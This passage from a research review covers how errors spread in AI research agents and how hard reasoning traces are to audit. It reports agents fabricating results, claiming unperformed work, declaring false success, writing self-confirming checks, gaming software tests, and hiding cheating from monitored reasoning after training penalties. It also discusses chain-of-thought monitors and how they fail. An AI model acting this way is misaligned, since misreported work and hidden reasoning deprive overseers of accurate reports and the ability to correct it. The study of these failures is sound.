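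The faults appear early partly because Claude was looking for the *earliest* fault that led to the failure. Human annotators had already marked a "decisive" step in each Who&When run, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on.

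In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", and still reported the gyms as verified. No agent acted on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs that had it (88%).

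These figures probably make the missed opportunities look more obvious than they were, because a telling detail in a log is easier to spot when you know the run failed. Wang, Wen and colleagues didn't apply the same procedure to successful runs, so it isn't clear how often those also contain ignored evidence. They also had no second set of human annotations to compare with Claude's judgments about evidence.

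Noticing a problem was rarely enough to fix it. Something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and the system responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but left in place the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in a different form.

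Saved copies of a run are of limited use for recovering from an early mistake. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the mistake after a restore. In the other four, false information had already spread to places that a restore would not reach. Claude based these judgments on the logs, and nobody restored the runs to test them.

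Some of the failures may not have been cascades. In the Who&When collection, 26 of the 58 runs of the Magentic-One system crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. About 16 of the 95 runs that Claude read ended this way. An early mistake may well have spoiled those runs too, but the wrong answer came from the software.

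### Errors in runs that succeed

Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 deep-research runs by giving 465 questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two harnesses. The runs include both successes and failures, so they can show how often agents make a mistake and still get the right answer. Language models proposed which spans of a run contained errors, and human experts reviewed these. A span counted only if it contained a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses didn't count as errors.

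They found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs and in 36.9% of successful ones. They also report that 1,890 of the 2,790 runs contained an error, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many runs fall into each group:

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error | about 1,390 | about 500 | 73% |
| No error found | about 40 | about 860 | 4% |

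More than a quarter of the runs with an error still ended with the right answer. Some agents recovered, and others reached the right answer even though part of their argument had no support. A benchmark counts both as successes. In a research paper, an unsupported step is a flaw even if the conclusion is true, and there is usually no answer key to check the conclusion against.

The difference between 73% and 4% may overstate how much errors matter. The experts could see the correct answer while they worked, so they may have looked harder for errors in failed runs.

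Only 2.9% of the spans in which the agent searched contained an error, compared with 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. First errors in failed runs were most common near the beginning and end. These results are more mixed than those from the 95 failed runs.

Hirsch and colleagues found that most errors in AI-Q, a deep-research system from Nvidia, came late. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received to tell whether it had introduced an error or passed one on. In final reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its sources didn't support, and the rest were problems with citations.

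In AI-Q, the earlier agents, which wrote research notes, made mistakes in 71% of the sentences tested, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. Apparently, either much of the earlier agents' output never reached the report or the orchestrator introduced its own problems. The study covered 20 report topics and used a language model as the judge. The model's labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

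Whether errors appear to come early or late depends a lot on what counts as an error. A missing citation is a local problem that an agent can easily create on the last page, while choosing the wrong snooker match early on affects everything after it. Hirsch and colleagues don't measure how much each error matters to a report's conclusions, so their 84.7% figure is compatible with early mistakes causing most of the serious damage.

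Their results suggest one way to protect information as it moves between agents. They replaced the research notes with passages taken directly from the sources and told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The share of claims that the cited sources supported rose by 5%, with no loss in report quality.

Evidence from scientific tasks is thinner. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) provides step-by-step records of AI agents working on 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. Of the 116 runs with a detected error, 68.1% had their first error at the first step. Bansal and Balaji suggest that monitoring the first tool calls could prevent most failures.

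That conclusion seems too strong. Bansal and Balaji acknowledge that the harness is partly responsible, since an agent usually starts by calling a tool. Half of the runs by the three leading models they tested had no more than two steps, so there were few later steps where a first error could occur. The software also detected errors by looking for failed tool calls and phrases such as "let me correct". It therefore found mistakes that a tool had flagged or the agent had noticed, but a cascade depends on mistakes that nobody notices.

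The errors they counted also had little connection with failure. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08, but a language model judged 84% of Claude's runs and 89% of GPT-5.4's to be successful. That difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. An agent that uses its tools in more complicated ways will produce more error messages, but it can recover from most of them.

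Finding the first serious error is difficult even with the whole record available. Wang, Feng and colleagues built a test, TELBench, from 1,000 of their runs, each with at least one error. Given only the question and the full run, the best language model identified the first error in 15.7% of cases. The researchers then built an auditing system that lists an agent's claims, checks the evidence for each and traces which later parts of the run rely on that claim. The best result with this system was 24.1%, and 12% on the harder runs.

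## What goes wrong when AI systems carry out whole research projects?

Most of the agents described so far answered questions with known answers. Whole research projects are harder to grade because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Into the Unknown* by asking ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own computational papers. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Their proposals gave the study 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

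Nine agents attempted every problem. They had the original paper, its code and data, the full list of conditions, plenty of computing power and no time limit. Each submission consisted of a paper, code and logs, and had to pass three gates. The integrity gate tested whether the paper's claims matched the code and logs, the completeness gate tested whether all the required material was there, and the last gate tested whether the work met the scientist's standard. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity gate, one passed the completeness gate and none passed the last.

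| Model | Passed integrity gate (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
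| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The newest models did much better than slightly older ones from the same companies, but progress wasn't steady. Claude Opus 5 met fewer of the integrity conditions than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 met far more than either.

The gates were very strict, because failing one condition meant failing the gate. Submissions had about 18 integrity conditions on average, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass the integrity gate only 15% of the time. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the conditions, GPT-6 Astra passed that gate with 13 submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 with nine each. The other six agents still had no passing submissions. Some of the failures were also minor. For example, 128 submissions lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation runs. But 83 missed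 the scientific targets.

### How far to trust the grades

GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own, and came first. To test the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the original papers' authors to criticize some of the AI-written papers. The authors made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and the automatic grades matched all of them. For major weaknesses that both the authors and the grading conditions covered, the match was 83%. Because the test started from the authors' criticisms, it can't measure how often the grader gives sound work a failing grade.

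Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original grader had passed six. Both graders found the fewest integrity problems in the OpenAI agents' work and the most in that of the open-weight models. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be due to chance. The ranking of agents therefore looks more reliable than the number of passes.

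Agents also fell short in a smaller study with human graders, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave them six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

### When the check repeats the mistake

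Of the 114 submissions that failed the integrity gate, 90 had a paper that didn't match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent never did. Many had more than one of these problems, but the counts don't show whether one led to another.

Lee and colleagues also read the trajectories of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. In 34, it recognized that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution, and in 21 it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

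One of their examples is clearly a cascade. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but this program took its list of experiments from the first. It reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run, and the agent continued to rely on that result in later reviews. A check against the original plan would have found the missing experiments.

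By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method did worse than the existing one on all three additional materials it tested. It still wrote the paper and reported the shortfall. The project failed to meet its goal, but no hidden error passed from one stage to the next.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong claims

A number that contradicts the evidence may be a real result that the agent misreported, not an invention. To find out how often agents invented numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions to the agents' own files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six weren't in the files, but an agent may have calculated them without saving them.

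Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The sample contained too many easily traced claims, and correcting for this lowers the share from 89% to 81%. In one case, an agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, the existing method that the new one was meant to improve on. In another, a reported error of 0.045 was the standard deviation from a different experiment. One paper said a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

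These mistakes can start a small cascade. The experiment that produced the 0.9992 may have been sound, but once the paper credits the score to the wrong method, any comparison between the two methods is wrong too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled each number separately and didn't trace which conclusions depended on it, so it isn't clear how many of the 47 led to further errors.

Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test, because a number attributed to the wrong result still appears in them. This test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the results. Of the 85 numbers the program certified, people had traced 78 to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a number it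 doesn't certify needs a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no relationship between how long a run took and whether its submission passed the integrity gate, once they adjusted for the agent and the research problem. Before the adjustment, the median run took 2.3 hours among submissions that passed and 9.2 hours among those that failed, but the slower agents were also generally the weaker ones. The adjusted result is evidence against mistakes simply accumulating over time, which should make integrity problems more common in longer projects. It doesn't rule out cascades, because a long run may consist mostly of waiting for one calculation to finish.

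### Four attempts and three failures

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper. It shows how a project goes wrong from one stage to the next, which grades and counts can't do. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, hypotheses, planning, evaluation, revision and outlining. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the paper. Three of the four attempts failed.

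One of the failures involved a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen in an environment so that another network can practise on the predictions. The project built on Dreamer, an existing system whose world model learns by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The plan was to have the world model reconstruct a vision-language model's representation of each image instead, so that it might keep the details that matter for a task.

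People checked this idea before the work began. An author of one of the papers that inspired it said it was worth exploring. An author of the other had already tried something similar and warned that it could lose detail needed for control. Trehan and Chopra decided to go ahead, and the following problems came later:

| Stage | What went wrong | What it affected | A check that might have caught it |
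|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The plan used a fixed set of data from random actions, but Dreamer needs to collect new data as it learns | The baseline and any comparison with it | Someone who knows Dreamer reads the plan |
| Code | The agent rewrote Dreamer in PyTorch, although the original used TensorFlow | Image sizes, data formats and the baseline's performance | Run the baseline alone and compare it with published results |
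| Code | The new version received zeros instead of the real rewards | The part of the system that learns from rewards learned nothing, and the evaluation measures became meaningless | Look at the rewards before training |
| Code | One command stopped the new training signal from reaching the part it was meant to train | The project's central idea | Test whether the signal changes that part of the model |
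| Analysis | The baseline scored 95% below established results | The whole comparison | The evaluation agent caught this and judged the test invalid |

Nobody has tested the first four checks, but each looks like much less work than finishing the experiment. Comparing the results with published ones seems especially useful, because it could have revealed a broken baseline even if nobody knew the cause. Checking the idea couldn't have caught any of these faults, because the plan and the code didn't exist yet.

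Trehan and Chopra describe the failure as a cascade that began with the need to recreate Dreamer. That description fits part of the failure. The agent's choice of PyTorch led to a rewrite that introduced the false rewards, which ruined the evaluation. They also attribute the blocked training signal to the false rewards, but it looks like a separate mistake, since zeros in the reward data would not add a command elsewhere in the code. The flawed plan was also separate. Correcting the rewards alone would therefore have left at least two serious faults, though this isn't certain because nobody corrected the faults one at a time and reran the project.

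The evaluation agent stopped the broken comparison from becoming a paper, but only after the pipeline had spent the effort on the experiment.

In one of the other two failures, a method for planning ahead ran so slowly that it completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour. Claude Code replaced it with a simpler method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. The evaluation agent noticed this as well. The design also had a separate flaw. The test environment was so easy that both the new method and the baseline had perfect scores, so the experiment could not have distinguished them even with the right code.

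In the remaining failed project, which was about cooperation between agents, the coding agent kept installing an outdated library. After switching to the right one, it would blame the library for an unrelated error and switch back. It also wrote a simplified prototype instead of the full method. The project stopped at the coding stage, so these problems never affected an analysis or a paper.

### Six kinds of failure

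Trehan and Chopra group the problems from all four attempts into six kinds:

- The agents preferred familiar tools and data formats from their training, even when the instructions specified others.
- They simplified the method when the work became difficult.
- They lost track of earlier decisions, such as experimental settings.
- They declared success despite clear failures.
- They lacked the specialist knowledge needed to choose suitable baselines or anticipate problems.
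- They designed weak experiments, for example by running a test with only one random seed.

Any of these can stay within one stage or spread to others. An outdated library that causes a crash is a local problem, while a forgotten setting can make every later comparison unfair. False claims of success are especially likely to spread. Trehan and Chopra found that some occurred because the evaluation agent read reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs, so mistakes in the reports could carry over into the evaluation.

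The one successful attempt had some of the same problems. It tested whether a chatbot's answers become inconsistent when a user tries to trick it into breaking its safety rules. The method worked badly, so the revision agent turned the project into a study of why the method failed. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions.

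Even this project was not fully autonomous. The system failed to flag faulty outputs until a person intervened, and people toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. Trehan and Chopra had also chosen the idea partly because it was easier to carry out. It is therefore unclear whether the project succeeded because of the human help or because it was easier. With only four attempts and no systematic counts, the study is better evidence of how projects can fail than of how often they do.

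### What a reviewer misses without the code

The failed projects left obvious signs of trouble in their code and logs, but those signs can be missing from a finished paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 117 papers that three agents wrote on 13 computer science topics. Their system, ResearchArena, gave the agents short guidelines and let them choose the idea, run the experiments and write the paper.

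An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human-written submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, averaged 5.42 after weighting for the acceptance rate. Three AI agents then reviewed the same AI-written papers with access to the code and logs, and the scores fell. People also inspected every paper and its files for specific failures:

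| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments don't match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

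Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

The fall in scores may not be due only to the code and logs, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at telling good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a 1.52-point gap for human reviewers. Still, access to the records probably helps. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an audit of earlier AI-scientist systems that identified flaws with 53.7% accuracy from papers alone and 81.5% with records of the work.

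Zhang and colleagues describe three failure modes: fabricated results, underpowered experiments, and mismatches between the plan and what the agent did. Their "fabricated" category includes bad references and any mismatch between the paper and its results or code, so it may contain misattributed numbers like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. But some cases were plainly inventions, including baselines that Kimi Code reported but never ran.

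These failures probably spread in different ways. A fake reference often affects nothing else. A study that tests one small dataset has a design weakness that careful analysis can't repair. Claude Code sometimes fabricated results after an experiment had failed, which is a cascade from the experiment to the paper. The percentages don't show how often any of this happened, because they record whether a paper had a problem rather than where the problem began.

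More computing power did not fix the weak experiments. When Codex repeated its work on eight of the topics using eight faster processors instead of a single slower one, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

### How much comes from earlier stages?

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) classified failures in 800 research runs to try to separate the two kinds of error. They identified 45 patterns and sorted most of them by stage, but grouped separately those that span several stages, such as error propagation and goal drift. The same patterns occurred in all eight combinations of model and harness. They concluded that the models themselves lack the ability to check their results, revise them and question their approach. But no model ran in more than one harness, so the study can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

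To measure the effect of weak early work, *ResearchFlow-Eval* runs projects in two ways. In an end-to-end run, each stage uses the system's own earlier work. In a stagewise run, each stage starts from good inputs taken from a published paper. The comparison used a project on predicting movement from brain recordings, and two language models scored the results out of 100:

| | Overall, end to end | Overall, good inputs | Experiment stage, end to end | Experiment stage, good inputs |
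|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 45.0 | 66.3 | 40.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 57.2 | 73.9 | 52.5 | 83.9 |
| Kimi Code (K3) | 59.5 | 71.7 | 57.9 | 76.8 |

Good inputs raised the overall score in every run, under both graders. This is the most direct evidence here that weak early work damages later stages. The systems still lost many points even with good inputs, so they also made new mistakes within stages.

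The gains probably overstate the effect of removing errors. The paper's plan was free of the system's mistakes, but it was also known to work, and the graders' criteria came from the same paper. A system with a different but sound plan could score lower. The comparison also covers only one project, with two runs per system in each mode.

The systems' own progress reports were unreliable too. The project required them to establish ten claims, six of them about experimental results. In their first end-to-end runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight claims, but the original grader found that only three of Sol's claims and four of Astra's met their criteria. A next stage that relies on such a report can start with several claims that the experiments never established.

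## Why are errors in long hidden reasoning hard to catch?

If an agent's progress report is unreliable, a reviewer can try to look at how the agent reached its conclusions. But the company that runs the model may withhold the reasoning. If the reviewer does get a reasoning trace, it may omit what led to the answer or be too long to check. The finished paper also usually leaves out the options the agent rejected.

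### What users can see

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users rarely get to read all of it. Access differs by company, as the developer documentation shows (Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and, for the Grok models, SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*).

| Company | Models | What the user can read |
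|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | A summary, on request |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | A summary, on request |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | A summary, on request |
| SpaceXSI | Grok 4.7 | A summary |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | The full reasoning |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Vercel, a cloud company that gives developers access to the model through its gateway, documents a summary option for it too. OpenAI also has gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display that model's full reasoning and notes that the company's hosted models don't offer this.

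A summary can easily leave out an error. Anthropic says that a different model summarizes the reasoning and preserves the key ideas, but an early guess, or a reason to doubt it, may not look like a key idea. In the tutor study, the full trace might include the thought that a blank mark could mean a student dropped out, while the summary might include only the removal of incomplete rows. Asking the model directly may not help either, because Anthropic warns that its newest models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in an answer.

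These limits apply to customers. The companies can still read their own models' full reasoning, so their staff and monitoring software are in a better position to catch errors than a university that rents the model.

### Does the trace show what drove the answer?

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint suggesting an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it.

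*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a strict version of the test. The researchers added a sentence in which the user tentatively suggests the correct answer. They kept only cases where the model was wrong without the hint and right with it, then dropped three because the trace mentioned relying on the suggestion. The remaining traces read like independent solutions. The paper reports that metrics designed to detect unfaithful reasoning fail where models are wrong, which is where a reviewer most needs them.

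The best-known results are from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The Japanese edition, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), gives 39% for DeepSeek R1. It also reports that Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times longer when it left out the hint, often because it worked through the options one by one. Long, careful-looking reasoning is therefore not good evidence that the model has disclosed everything.

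Those models are now old, and the percentages depend on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that faithfulness changes with where and how researchers give the cue. The hint test also checks for only one omission, so a trace that fails it may still describe calculations the model really did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning, but it may need to write out a long derivation to get it right.

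That protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much computation in a single step, so it solves hard problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back in. A model that can do more in each step has less need to write.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Both abilities affect *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor, often another AI model, can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour. It found that models do better without written reasoning if their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. Reinforcement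 learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

This is less reassuring than OpenAI's position in March, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that better base models can do more without written reasoning. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

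The most discussed case is GPT-6 Astra, which safety researchers say appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). It may therefore be one of the hardest agents to check by reading its reasoning. Yet in Lee and colleagues' study of open scientific problems, it was also the model that most often passed the integrity gate, which checks whether papers match their code and logs.

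### Finding an error in a long trace

OpenAI says its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. A token is a short piece of text, roughly three-quarters of a word on average, so 25,000 tokens come to about 19,000 words, or 80 minutes of reading. A research project involves many such responses.

Even a reader with enough time may miss the error. In the TELBench test, language models usually failed to find the first error, even with a purpose-built auditing system.

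Bansal and Balaji tried the easier task of predicting from a run's record whether it had succeeded. They trained two kinds of neural network on their scientific runs, and both scored below 0.42, where random guessing scores 0.5. About 87% of the runs they evaluated had succeeded, so the networks had few failures to learn from. A larger collection of runs might give better results.

How hard an error is to catch also depends on its kind. In the same runs, 66.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were misuse of tools, which often produces an error message. For GPT-5.4, 83.6% were errors of reasoning. Reasoning errors were counted only if the agent itself appeared to notice them, so there may have been others.

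It is hard to tell which reasoning steps are important, so reviewers can't easily save time by reading only those. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* argues that the steps that seem important can differ from the steps that affect the output. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) showing that a model can keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A reviewer could therefore spend an hour checking arguments that had no influence on the result.

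The points where an agent chooses between candidates are probably a better place to start looking for errors. In Wang, Feng and colleagues' deep-research runs, errors were far more common at those points than during searches.

### What the finished paper leaves out

Those choices are mostly missing from the final paper. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *pAI-Econ-claude*, describe a system that helps economists develop theories. They point out that if an agent picks the wrong family of economic models, the result "still reads as a model". A derivation with an unstated assumption that a quantity is positive still reads as a proof. A reviewer can see these mistakes most easily while the agent is choosing, because the alternatives are still there to compare.

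Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much a paper conceals. They gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 an invented task, in which a hidden rule sorts sequences of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject". Neither the task nor its usual datasets could have been in the systems' training data. The researchers then tested for four pitfalls.

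The first was choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets used to measure a method. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets with random names. In some runs it also saw the best existing score on each dataset, with higher scores meaning easier datasets. In The AI Scientist-v2's research plans, 47% of choices came from the easiest group when it saw the scores, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and, in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered.

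To test for data leakage (using test data during training), the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. A method that learned the true rule could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. They found no leakage. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. The papers did not always disclose the change.

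To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and planted label errors that made one look worse. Neither system seemed to pick the more flattering measure. When the prompt listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs. When the prompt listed the other first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead.

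The last pitfall was selecting results after seeing the test scores. Luo and colleagues took five versions of an experiment, ranked from best to worst, and swapped their test scores so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and choose the same version as before. After the swap, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the top version 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the bottom version 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory chose the top version 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%.

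A paper that reports only the winning version would look the same in either case. To test what a reviewer could detect, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each pitfall, half of which had the problem. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each project, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Pitfall | Correct, paper only | Correct, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
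|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance, catching 47% of flawed projects with a 44% false alarm rate. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 78%, and the false alarm rate fell to 30%.

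Some of this gain may come from how the researchers built the test. Leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers added them by hand. They describe adding leakage by changing the code and the logs. If they left the paper as it was, a reviewer who saw only the paper had no evidence of leakage to find. The instructions also told the model which pitfall to look for, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't know.

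The false alarms would be a bigger problem if pitfalls were less common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a pitfall. At the same rates, the model would flag 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound projects, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The model could help a person decide what to examine, but it couldn't safely reject papers by itself.

Still, the reviewer in this test did better when shown the record of the experiments and the code that ran them. A pipeline can keep both even when the provider withholds the model's private reasoning.

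### Checking the result without the reasoning

People can check some results without knowing how the model reached them. Proof-checking programs such as Lean test whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem is proved, even if the model found the proof through a series of bad guesses. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended.

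Most research has no complete check of this kind. Zhu and colleagues note that software can verify an economic model's algebra or numerical solutions, but this doesn't establish that the model's assumptions fit the institution it describes. In the tutor study, a program can likewise confirm that 280 is 80% of 350, but it can't determine from the data file alone that a blank mark means a student dropped out.

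Visible reasoning can help in such cases, and there is good evidence that it helps monitors detect cheating. Naru News describes a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that quit software tests early to make them look like passes. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The researchers also penalized a model in training for reasoning about cheating. It cheated less but didn't stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating.

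Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that such monitoring is imperfect and may be fragile. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that more recent research suggests monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

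The benefit is probably smaller for honest mistakes. A model that cheats may write that it is about to skip the tests, which a monitor can recognize without knowing much about the project. An agent that misunderstands the blank marks is unaware of its error. Its trace may faithfully record that it is removing missing data, but a reader would need to know what the blanks mean to see the problem.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

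If a reviewer spots a mistake in an open-weight model's reasoning, whoever runs the model can simply stop it, edit the text and let it continue from there. Hosted models allow much less. Anthropic, for example, returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which the harness must send back unchanged. The system ignores any correction a user types into the empty field where the reasoning would normally appear.

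Editing the trace may not change the answer. Some tests of faithfulness cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the model's answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two such studies, from 2023 and 2024, which found signs that the written reasoning may not determine the answer, especially in larger models. If an inserted mistake doesn't affect the answer, an inserted correction might not either. But those studies predate most of today's reasoning models, and they didn't test whether corrections help.

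A reviewer may also interrupt late, when the model has already settled on its answer and is only adding justification, as Boppana and colleagues describe. The model might still change its answer, but the reviewer can't tell from the text when it settled on one.

An agent's tool calls are a more practical place to step in. Claude stops whenever it calls a tool, so the harness can show the call to a person before running it. In the tutor study, that person could see the line of code that deletes the blank rows before it runs. Users can also choose to see the short progress updates that some Claude models write between tool calls.

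But any correction at this point has to come as a new message or tool result, while the earlier reasoning stays in the model's context. Serval's experiment with a small model suggests this could be a problem, because one reminder of the correct count often failed to fix the model's count permanently.

Stopping between stages avoids this difficulty if the next agent starts from a file instead of the previous agent's reasoning. In Zhu and colleagues' system, agents communicate only through files. Each agent reads the files that earlier agents wrote and adds its own, and a person can edit them before the next agent starts. The correction then replaces the mistake instead of appearing alongside it.

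The disadvantage is that the person has to wait for the stage to finish and can see only what the agent wrote in the file. For the tutor study, a useful file would include the row counts before and after cleaning and the other explanations the agent had considered for a blank mark.

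## Do human checkpoints reduce failures?

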